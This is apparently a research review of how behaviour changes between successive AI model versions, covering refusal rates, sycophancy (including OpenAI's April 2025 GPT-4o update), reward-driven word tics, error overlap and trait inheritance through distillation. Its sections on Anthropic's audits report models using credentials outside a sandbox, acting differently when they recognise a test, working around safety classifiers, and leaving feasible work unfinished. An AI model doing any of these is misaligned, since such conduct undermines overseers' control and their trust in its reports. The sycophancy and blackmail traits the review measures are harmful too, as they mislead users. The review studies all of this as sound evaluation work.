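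Between the same two Llama models, the refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 6.1% in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study but rose from 6.6% to 8.6% in Al Hasan and Biswas's. Both results can be right, because the studies used different prompts and scoring methods. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to judge offensive texts in the role of someone from a particular group, and looked for standard refusal phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of each reply. Al Hasan and Biswas gave models statements about such groups and used judge models to score the replies. An early Llama model's tendency to open with an apology could therefore raise its measured refusal rate much more in the first study.

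Al Hasan and Biswas's claim of stability is too broad. It holds for two families on one kind of prompt, and even there the difference in refusal rates between the families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), because each family had few generations. They suggest that models within a family are alike because of the developer's training objectives. That would make the likeness a result of a common cause rather than copying.

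### One version, two interfaces

People can reach the same commercial model through a website or an API, the connection programmers use. The two often differ in their system prompts and safety layers, and most researchers test only the API.

Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website, explaining that a number would lend the claim credibility. Through the API, it gave a rating of 25 in all 20 runs.

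In February 2026, Opus 4.5 through the API and Opus 4.6 on the website both gave a rating of 15 without refusing. Scarso and colleagues describe this as the erosion of a refusal. On the website, refusals fell from 100% with Opus 4.1 to zero with Opus 4.6, but there had been no earlier refusals through the API. Comparing Opus 4.1 on the website with Opus 4.5 through the API would also show a fall from 100% to zero, but not whether the model or the interface was responsible.

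Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the newer version refused less often. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, while GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of its 20 runs. Taken alone, the February difference could easily be due to chance.

A model's behavior can change while its version name stays the same. In one test on the website, Grok 4's ratings of the claim ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no announced change of version, while the average through the API remained 24.8. Scarso and colleagues link the shift to a reported system prompt update that xAI, the developer, did not document. Researchers comparing releases therefore need to know the date and access route of each test as well as the version name. Testing the old and new versions at the same time through the same interface, as Weidener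 and colleagues did with Opus, removes some of the uncertainty, but each version may still have its own filter.

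## Changes in persona and conduct between released versions

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested how 60 models from 13 companies behave in situations such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. Filters that block requests about toxins have little to do with this behavior. Every model received the same system prompt through an API, without company prompts or product features. How often models gave way to the user changed a great deal between older and newer versions. How they resisted or gave way depended more on which company had built them.

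### Nine conversations with a stubborn user

Parikh wrote nine scenes. In each, the user makes a demand over four messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. Some users insist on a false claim, such as water boiling at 100 degrees everywhere. Some want a document the model shouldn't write, such as a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Others want approval for a bad plan, such as quitting a job to day-trade. Each model normally went through each scene twice.

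For each scene, Parikh wrote down in advance the position a model should keep. A model "held" if it kept that position throughout and "folded" if it abandoned the position in any reply. Taking back a warning counts as folding. For example, a model folds if it cautions a student against leaving nursing school for an online shop and then apologizes for being negative, though Parikh acknowledges that many readers would find the apology reasonable.

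To classify the conversations, Parikh read 40 transcripts and defined 17 manners, such as naming the user's feeling or citing the model's own rules. Six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then applied the definitions, and a manner counted if at least three of them marked it. Their judgments of whether a model had held firm or given in closely matched Parikh's labels for 198 other transcripts (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Manners were harder to judge. On 50 transcripts, agreement on a similar scale was 0.66 among the language models and 0.46 among three human readers.

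Parikh used three of the scenes to develop the definitions, then wrote the other six and registered predictions before running them. Models folded in 22% of conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in the later six. Newer models folded less in both sets. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on a public index of capability was −0.64 in the first set and −0.69 in the second. The trend held when Parikh compared models only with others from the same company. Newer models are nearly always more capable, so the data can't show whether capability or some other change in training made them fold less.

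Some of the newest models are exceptions. Anthropic's models held in every conversation from the 4.5 generation until Claude Opus 5.5, which folded in three. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 took back their warning to the nursing student in both runs, and seven of them folded nowhere else, so a low overall rate can hide a specific weakness that recurs across versions. That weakness is not limited to OpenAI, since the 58 models in the later scenes folded in 83% of the conversations with the nursing student.

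### The manner that outlasts a version

The table shows how often models displayed four of the manners, first in the original scenes and then in the later ones. A dash means the manner was not in Parikh's profile of that company.

| Manner while holding | All models | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the user's feeling | 41%, 49% | 77%, 78% | 28%, 42% | – |
| Warns of consequences | 38%, 43% | 63%, 80% | 16%, 28% | – |
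| Offers an alternative | 45%, 63% | 63%, 91% | – | – |
| Cites its rules or its nature as an AI | 12%, 6% | – | 2%, 1% | 37%, 16% |

In the original scenes, differences between companies accounted for 59% of the variation among models in how often they named the user's feeling. Randomly shuffling the company labels still gives about 16% on average, so part of any such figure is due to chance. Six of the 17 manners differed between companies by more than chance would explain, and four of those six did so again in the later scenes.

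Each large company's models span several generations, with 15 OpenAI models in the original scenes, so a strong company effect means that successive versions resemble one another in manner. To check whether the effect arose because some companies had newer models in the sample, Parikh adjusted for release date, which reduced the 59% only to 56%.

In every company, the newest models name feelings and offer alternatives more often than the older ones, but how each company's models compare with other companies' models persists. Some of the differences between companies also depend on the scene. Google's models cited themselves much less in the later scenes, where the company effect on that manner was no longer significant. A company whose models hold more often also has more chances to show how they hold. When Parikh counted only conversations in which the model held, the differences in naming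 feelings and warning remained in both sets of scenes, but the difference in offering alternatives disappeared in the later set.

Parikh's data can't show whether a company's style persists because it was copied, as Gemini's doubt about the date was, or because of a common cause such as shared guidelines.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trait can also become stronger or weaker within days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

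OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

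Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial probably had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on whether people liked an answer at the time.

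By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the earlier version's restraint depended on the balance of rewards in training, and changing that balance was enough for its successor to lose it.

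### Whether sycophancy is declining

Later measurements show no consistent trend. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o in chat interface tests, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The researchers also tested the same model through the same API two months apart and got different results, so a small difference between two versions may mean little.

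*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares sycophancy in many models by release date. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has trended slightly upward, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Every model offered users more supporting than opposing considerations.

Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic from version 2.0 to 2.5, then less so in 3.0. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement, and a judge model scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The smaller Flash models averaged 1.43 in Gemini 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. These averages include runs with instructions against sycophancy. Without such instructions, all the 2.0 models together averaged 1.90 and the 2.5 models 2.64.

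The system prompt affected scores more than the model version did. A direct instruction to challenge false premises cut the average score across all eight models from 2.21 to 1.16. Keough's scores should be read with some caution because the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the lowest score. The five people who checked its judgments included Keough and three family members. Judgments from an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, broadly matched Gemini's.

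These results are compatible with Parikh's finding that newer models give in less. Parikh measured whether a model gives up a particular position after repeated pressure, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measured how much it supports, agrees with and flatters people in general. A model can become firmer about arithmetic and remain just as flattering, so a single sycophancy score may combine traits that change separately.

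### How goblins spread through the GPT-5 versions

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI withdrew the model within days. A more trivial habit, using the words "goblin" and "gremlin", lasted through several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, while its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

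Most of the goblins came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then followed the habit back through training:

1. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for nerdy, playful answers. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.
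2. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.
3. Answers that models write during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics.
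4. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

The evidence for the reward's role is good because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems. The last step is less certain because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same reward may have acted on GPT-5.5 directly as well as through the earlier models' answers. Training a version without the creature examples would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't report the rates needed to calculate a retention ratio.

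OpenAI investigated its models' shift toward goblins because it kept growing from version to version. Habits that faded on their own would have attracted no attention, so this case can't show how common such growth is.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding tool. Users can run a command that removes this instruction and restores the mentions of goblins.

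### Claude's scores from version to version

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report of test results, with its major releases. One recurring test is an automated behavioral audit, in which a judge model scores transcripts of the new model on many traits. In its May 2026 card, Anthropic grouped the results under headings such as cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusal to cooperate and misleading users.

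The overall score for misaligned behavior has not improved with every release. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had a rate about as low as Opus 4.5's, though some misaligned behaviors increased. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, so it was an improvement over the previous Mythos model but not over the previous release.

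An overall score also combines changes in opposite directions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

Three measures have published figures for several versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes the audit's sycophancy scores, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures for how often recognizing a test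 affected a model's behavior.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | 39% | – | 21% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Sycophancy score | – | 1.77 | – | 1.60 | – |
| Let awareness of a test affect a choice | – | 32% | 35% | 36% | 43% |

The fall in sandbox escapes is far too large to be noise. The improvement in sycophancy is small, and although each average covers about 4,000 investigations, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* notes that the scores come without confidence bounds. Parikh's scenes suggest that sycophancy got worse, since Opus 5.5 was the first recent Claude model to give in to pressure. But that result comes from three conversations, and Anthropic scores unprompted praise, agreement and contrition rather than resistance to pressure.

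A new version can improve on these measures and get worse on others. Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so these figures compare successive versions. Follow-up tests found that changing the instructions and the surrounding software could reduce these early stops.

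The tests also change. Anthropic updated its test of harmful influence campaigns for Opus 5, so results from Opus 5 onward can't be compared directly with older ones. For the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so an outsider who tests the public service may see different conduct. The figures in the table are safer to compare because each row uses one measure for all its models.

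### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than in ordinary use. If newer versions recognize tests more often, their scores could improve without any change in their ordinary behavior.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To check for test awareness, Anthropic has an investigator examine a model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity links awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts. It and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic concedes that this makes their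 conduct in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

cheema objects that Anthropic measures awareness but offers little or no estimate of its effect. The 43% doesn't show whether the affected choices became better or worse. In the sandbox test, for instance, a model might decide that escaping is the intended solution to a puzzle, and awareness would then make it look worse than it is.

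A rough calculation suggests that rising test awareness could explain only part of the drop in sandbox escapes and the improvement in sycophancy scores. Suppose Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 never escape the sandbox when they recognize the test, and both escape at the same rate when they don't. If awareness rose from 35% to 43%, the escape rate would fall from 21% to about 18%, but the measured rate fell to 3.1%. For sycophancy, if every recognized test got the best possible score of 1, the rise in awareness from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would explain about a quarter of the improvement.

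On these figures, most of the improvement in both measures has some other cause. But the awareness figures come from the behavioral audit, and models may recognize the sandbox test much more often. The interpretability tools may also miss some awareness, and a newer model may change its behavior more when it recognizes a test.

Parikh's results have the same weakness. A math teacher who insists four times that 5 × 9 is 54 is an unlikely user, and newer models may be quicker to suspect a test. Parikh's coders saw the models' replies but not their reasoning, so the study can't show how often the models suspected one.

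Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem because the model has little reason to suspect a test. OpenAI, for example, counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT traffic. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate includes only the cases that the monitoring caught, and it can't be compared with the 21% from the sandbox test, where escaping was usually the only way to finish the task.

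## How alike successive models are, and whether they share mistakes

The comparisons of released versions followed one trait at a time, such as refusal or sycophancy. Researchers have also measured how alike models are across many prompts and how often they make the same mistakes, but they have mostly done this across whole families of models and rarely compared a model with its direct successor.

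### Recognizing a family by its answers

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. They used another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Answers with similar content have similar embeddings. They defined the distance between two models as the average distance between their embeddings for the same prompt.

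For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbor came from the same family, compared with about 5 expected from random matching. But the nearest neighbor is not necessarily the version just before or after. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, and GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, although GPT-4o mini came out between them.

Most of these prompts have a correct answer, so two capable models will often agree whatever their history. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) avoided this problem by using prompts with no correct answer, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, usually 30 times each, and compared how often they gave each answer. The resulting distance is 0 if two models give every answer equally often and 1 if they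 have no answers in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbor was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It was right for 90% of GPT models but only 58% of Claude models and 55% of Gemini models. Each family covers several generations, so these figures don't show how close adjacent versions are. Hosting also matters, since the same model on two hosting services differed by a median of 0.23.

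Two of Bruckner's cases show that such a score doesn't reliably indicate ancestry. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, which Bruckner attributes to heavy further training. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to a Qwen3 model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner reports this as a statistical anomaly and makes no claim about intent.

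### From one generation to the next

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) directly measured the similarity of successive model generations in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open-weights models 250 prompts, many of them unfinished statements such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, they listed the 20 text fragments that each model ranked as the most likely continuations, reading these from a layer close to the output. They calculated the similarity of two models by dividing the number of fragments that appear on both lists by the number of distinct fragments across the two lists. If the lists share 8 fragments, they contain 32 distinct ones, and the similarity is 0.25.

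Some fragments rank highly whatever the prompt, especially in models with similar vocabularies. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between two models' lists for different prompts and subtracted it.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 3 | 0.33 |
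| Same family and generation, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Successive generations were therefore more alike than unrelated models, but only by 0.08. Each of the 30 pairs consists of a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model, often of very different sizes, so the figure covers only one change of generation at one company. It also mostly reflects how the models continue factual statements, so two models could score high and still differ greatly in how often they refuse requests or flatter users.

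Even when one model starts from another's weights, how similar the two are depends on the further training. Before the correction, Qwen2.5-32B and its developer's own chat version scored 0.81. The three fine-tuned models in the table, which were distilled from DeepSeek R1, averaged only 0.39 with their base models.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied chains of small models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in which developers had fine-tuned each model from the one before. They measured how often two models continued a sentence with the same fragment, and how similar the fragments were in meaning. By both measures, a model was most like its parent, less like its grandparent, and least like unrelated models. Exact agreement fell faster than similarity of meaning. Either a steady shift away from the ancestor or small random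 changes at each step would produce this pattern, so the results don't show which occurred.

### Do newer models give more conventional answers?

If all new models move toward the same answers, a model can come to resemble its competitors as well as its predecessor. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested this by asking 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each. When the models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When they were asked just to pick a word, 46% were "serendipity".

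Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

An answer scores 1 bit if it makes up half of the other models' answers and 3 bits if it makes up an eighth. A small adjustment keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

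Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases within a lineage tended to give more conventional answers, but this may partly reflect differences in model size. The correlation between release order and surprisal within lineages was −0.27 (p = 0.042). Because a lineage can include both large and small models, Parikh also compared small models only with small ones and large with large. The correlation then shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

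The trend also differs by developer. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but several later ones became less conventional again, with Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Excluding Claude restores a clear downward trend (−0.40, controlling for size), but Parikh decided to exclude it after seeing the results, so the finding is weak support for a general rule.

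A model's answers can change considerably without new pretraining. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, built from the same pretrained model, scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the gap came from V3.2 varying its answers more. When Parikh used each model's most likely answer instead of a random draw, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03. The two V4 models that followed scored 1.89 and 1.81 with random draws, so the large shift toward unusual answers did not continue.

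Related models also shared particular unusual answers. For 56 of 93 models, the nearest neighbor on this measure was a relative. Parikh would expect 43, based on how often and how far each model departs from the common answers. None of the 5,460 possible pairs stood out individually, however, so the 96 questions were too few to identify a model's parent, although they were enough to detect resemblance within families.

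### Counting shared mistakes

None of these scores measures whether two models are wrong on the same questions. Counting how often they give the same answer doesn't measure this either, because accurate models agree whenever both are right.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each get 200 wrong. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with an invented case where they overlap.

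| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, same answer | about 13 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | about 27 | 48 |

The models with overlapping errors give the same answer to 79% of the questions. Two unrelated models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90%, so overall agreement would make the unrelated pair look more alike. Kim and colleagues avoid this distortion by measuring agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. The overlapping pair gave the same answer to 72 of 120 such questions, or 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

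That percentage doesn't show how often the two models fail together, which is three times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Error consistency takes this into account. The version used here follows Goel and colleagues in counting different wrong answers as disagreement. The observed agreement is 79.2% and the expected agreement is 65.3%, so the score is (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.40.

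If one of these models graded the other without an answer key, it would mark 72 of the other's 200 wrong answers as correct, compared with about 13 if their errors were independent.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing.

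Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose two models err independently, but when either is wrong, it picks the same tempting option 70% of the time and the other two options 20% and 10% of the time. When both are wrong, they will give the same answer 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). A badly worded question or a common misconception could therefore account for much of the 60% agreement without any connection between the models.

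Comparing different kinds of pairs is more informative because the tempting options are the same for every pair. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to a pair's agreement. The last row of the table combines three of their estimates.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | – |
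| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, high accuracy therefore adds about six times as much as having the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer and architecture adds more than high accuracy does. The same-developer figure covers all of a developer's models, old and new, so it may understate how much successive versions have in common.

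Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, replacing an old checker with a more accurate one from another company will mean fewer errors, but a larger share of them may match the errors of the model being checked.

One pair on Helm, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, comes close to a direct succession. When both models answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is probably near the upper limit for a successor, because Llama 3.2 90B Vision adds vision to an existing language-only Llama model. A newly pretrained successor could share far fewer errors.

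Even 97% agreement doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, though there may be an undisclosed one.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each key overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, in some cases especially those from the same company. A developer who uses a new model to grade its predecessor could overestimate the old model in the same way. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

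### Why likeness does not prove copying

The first row of the TokenPrint table is the best evidence that two models can be similar without either having learned from the other. The models in that row come from Pythia, a suite of models of different sizes trained on the same text. They share no weights, yet they were more similar (0.35) than successive Qwen generations (0.25). Training on the same data could therefore account for all the similarity that Wu and colleagues found between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

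Having the same developer doesn't explain the Pythia result. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with other models trained on the same public text collection, this time using the models' final outputs. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project at the same organization, scored 0.43 with Pythia, as high as the Pythia models scored with one another. RWKV-4, which has a different kind of architecture, also scored 0.43. Cerebras-GPT, which another organization built with its own vocabulary and training recipe, scored 0.35. Models with no known relationship scored 0.15.

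Shared correct answers also don't explain the similarity. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 for similarity after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among their top 20 predicted tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Successive commercial models probably share less of their training data than the Pythia models do, but developers have little reason to discard good training text between versions.

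Common training methods can also make models alike. Parikh tested checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The pretrained model gave the census's most popular answer 23% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54%. Later stages added little. Part of the rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, because the pretrained model already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out an existing preference, and it could do the same in models from different companies.

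Developers can also push their models in the same direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to have more similar descriptions on Hugging Face than a parent and its child do. The study compared only descriptive data, such as licenses and languages, but behavior could follow the same pattern if developers make similar changes to a shared starting model.

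Another cause is convergence across the whole industry. Qiao and colleagues found that later models were closer to other families than earlier ones were. GPT-2, the oldest model and by far the most unusual, must account for some of this trend, and the researchers do not claim to know its cause. They do prove that copying isn't necessary for it:

average difference between two models ≤ T + √(κ₁ε₁/2) + √(κ₂ε₂/2)

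For each prompt, the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to any set of answers. T is the same gap between the answers their training aimed for. The quantity ε measures how far each model falls short of its own target, and κ limits how much more common any kind of prompt can be in use than in training. If T is 0.05, each κ is 1 and each ε is 0.005, the average difference can't exceed 0.15. Two developers who train well toward similar targets will therefore get similar models, even if neither has seen the other's. Nobody has measured these quantities for commercial models, so the theorem is only a possible explanation of the trend.

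Inheritance can still have a detectable effect alongside these other causes. Wu and colleagues gave the same prompts to DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher of the R1 students, and to 13 smaller models, then compared each smaller model's most common first word with DeepSeek-V3's. The R1 student built on Llama 3.1 8B matched DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B itself. The two smaller models share an origin, so DeepSeek's training is a plausible source of the extra 10 points. But Qwen3-14B, which is not an R1 student, matched on 86%, so ranking the models by likeness alone would have made it seem the more likely student.

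## Can fidelity and correlation be estimated from this evidence?

Few experiments provide all the scores needed to calculate a retention ratio. The table lists the ratios that come closest to being reusable. Two come from *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, which repeated much of Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* with open-weights models.

| Study and trait | Kind of succession | Retention ratio | Uncertainty | Main limit |
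|---|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues: weakened refusal, Qwen2.5 | Same base model, teacher's ordinary answers | 0.32 to 0.61 | Roughly 0 to 0.75 for the lowest, 0.5 to 0.75 for the highest | One student per condition |
| König and colleagues: weakened refusal, Llama-2 | Same base model, teacher's ordinary answers | About 0 to 0.32 | Roughly 0.15 to 0.34 for their preferred 0.25 | Jumps once the teacher is badly altered |
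| Vo and colleagues: owl preference, first step | Same base model, number lists | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.77 for single lineages | Two of three teachers chosen for high yields |
| Vo and colleagues: owl preference, each later step | Same base model, number lists | About 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.98 for single lineages | Ratio changes along the chain |
| Tang and Yen: accepting harm | Different base model, correct science answers | 0.75 and 0.88 | No interval | Much weaker with another teacher |
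| Tang and Yen: accepting harm | Different base model, teacher's scores only | 0.24 and 0.29 | No interval | Two students, one teacher model |
| *Open distillation of hereditary traits*: blackmail | Different base model, ordinary answers | About 0 or 0.2 | No interval | Depends on the student |
| *Open distillation of hereditary traits*: denying facts about China | Different base model, ordinary answers | 0.79 | No interval | No control student |
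| CTGT: censorship about China | Different base model, finance answers | −0.04 | Indistinguishable from zero | Narrow training data |

The last two ratios differ by more than 0.8 although both concern Chinese censorship, so knowing the trait is not enough to predict the ratio.

Only one experiment in the table isolates the influence of a teacher's judgments. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers to knowledge questions, which a teacher only scored. Students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the harm-avoiding one, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so about a quarter of the gap passed to the students, although they trained on no text the teachers wrote.

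Those two ratios don't show how the teachers differed. With students scored by the unaltered teacher as the baseline, the harm-accepting teacher passed on 0.28 of its shift to Qwen and 0.24 to Granite, while the harm-avoiding teacher passed on 0.05 and 0.52. The harm-avoiding teacher had moved only 5.7 points from the original model, so its ratios depend on very small differences between students.

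The table has no figure for models that keep their predecessor's weights, because the ratio for these models depends heavily on the further training. Roe and colleagues studied chains of such models, but they report judge scores rather than ratios and asked only 12 questions per trait.

There is even less evidence on correlations, and none of the studies in the table gives a parent-child correlation across many traits. The closest figure for errors shared between a model and its direct successor is the 97% rate of identical wrong answers between two Llama models, which is probably near the upper limit.

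### One step does not predict a chain

If each of ten steps retained the same fraction of the owl preference as the first step (0.556), 0.3% would remain. Vo and colleagues observed 21.1% at generation ten, about 75 times as much.

In the owl chains, only the first teacher learned its preference from explicit examples. Most single-step experiments also give the teacher its trait directly, through a prompt, a steering vector or explicit examples, so they measure the equivalent of the chain's first step, which was its least typical. König and colleagues leave open whether their effects would build up over several rounds.

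The later steps don't follow a constant ratio closely either. In one lineage, the best-fitting ratio predicted that 30% of answers would name the owl at generation ten, but only 18% did. Vo and colleagues warn that the intervals around their fitted ratios do not show that a constant ratio is the right model.

For a longer forecast, the choice of curve matters more than the measurement error. The next table extends four curves beyond the ten generations they describe. Two show the score from probing the model's activations, as a share of the teacher's score, and two show the answers that name the owl.

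| Measure and curve | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, constant ratio of 0.985 | 0.575 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Probe, power law | 0.575 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Owl answers, constant ratio of 0.91 | 22% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Owl answers, decline to a floor | 25% | 23% | 23% |

At generation 10, the two behavioral curves are 3 points apart, which is about the standard error of a rate based on the 180 answers from the three lineages. By generation 20, they are 14 points apart. Running another ten generations would therefore help more in telling the curves apart than analyzing the first ten more carefully.

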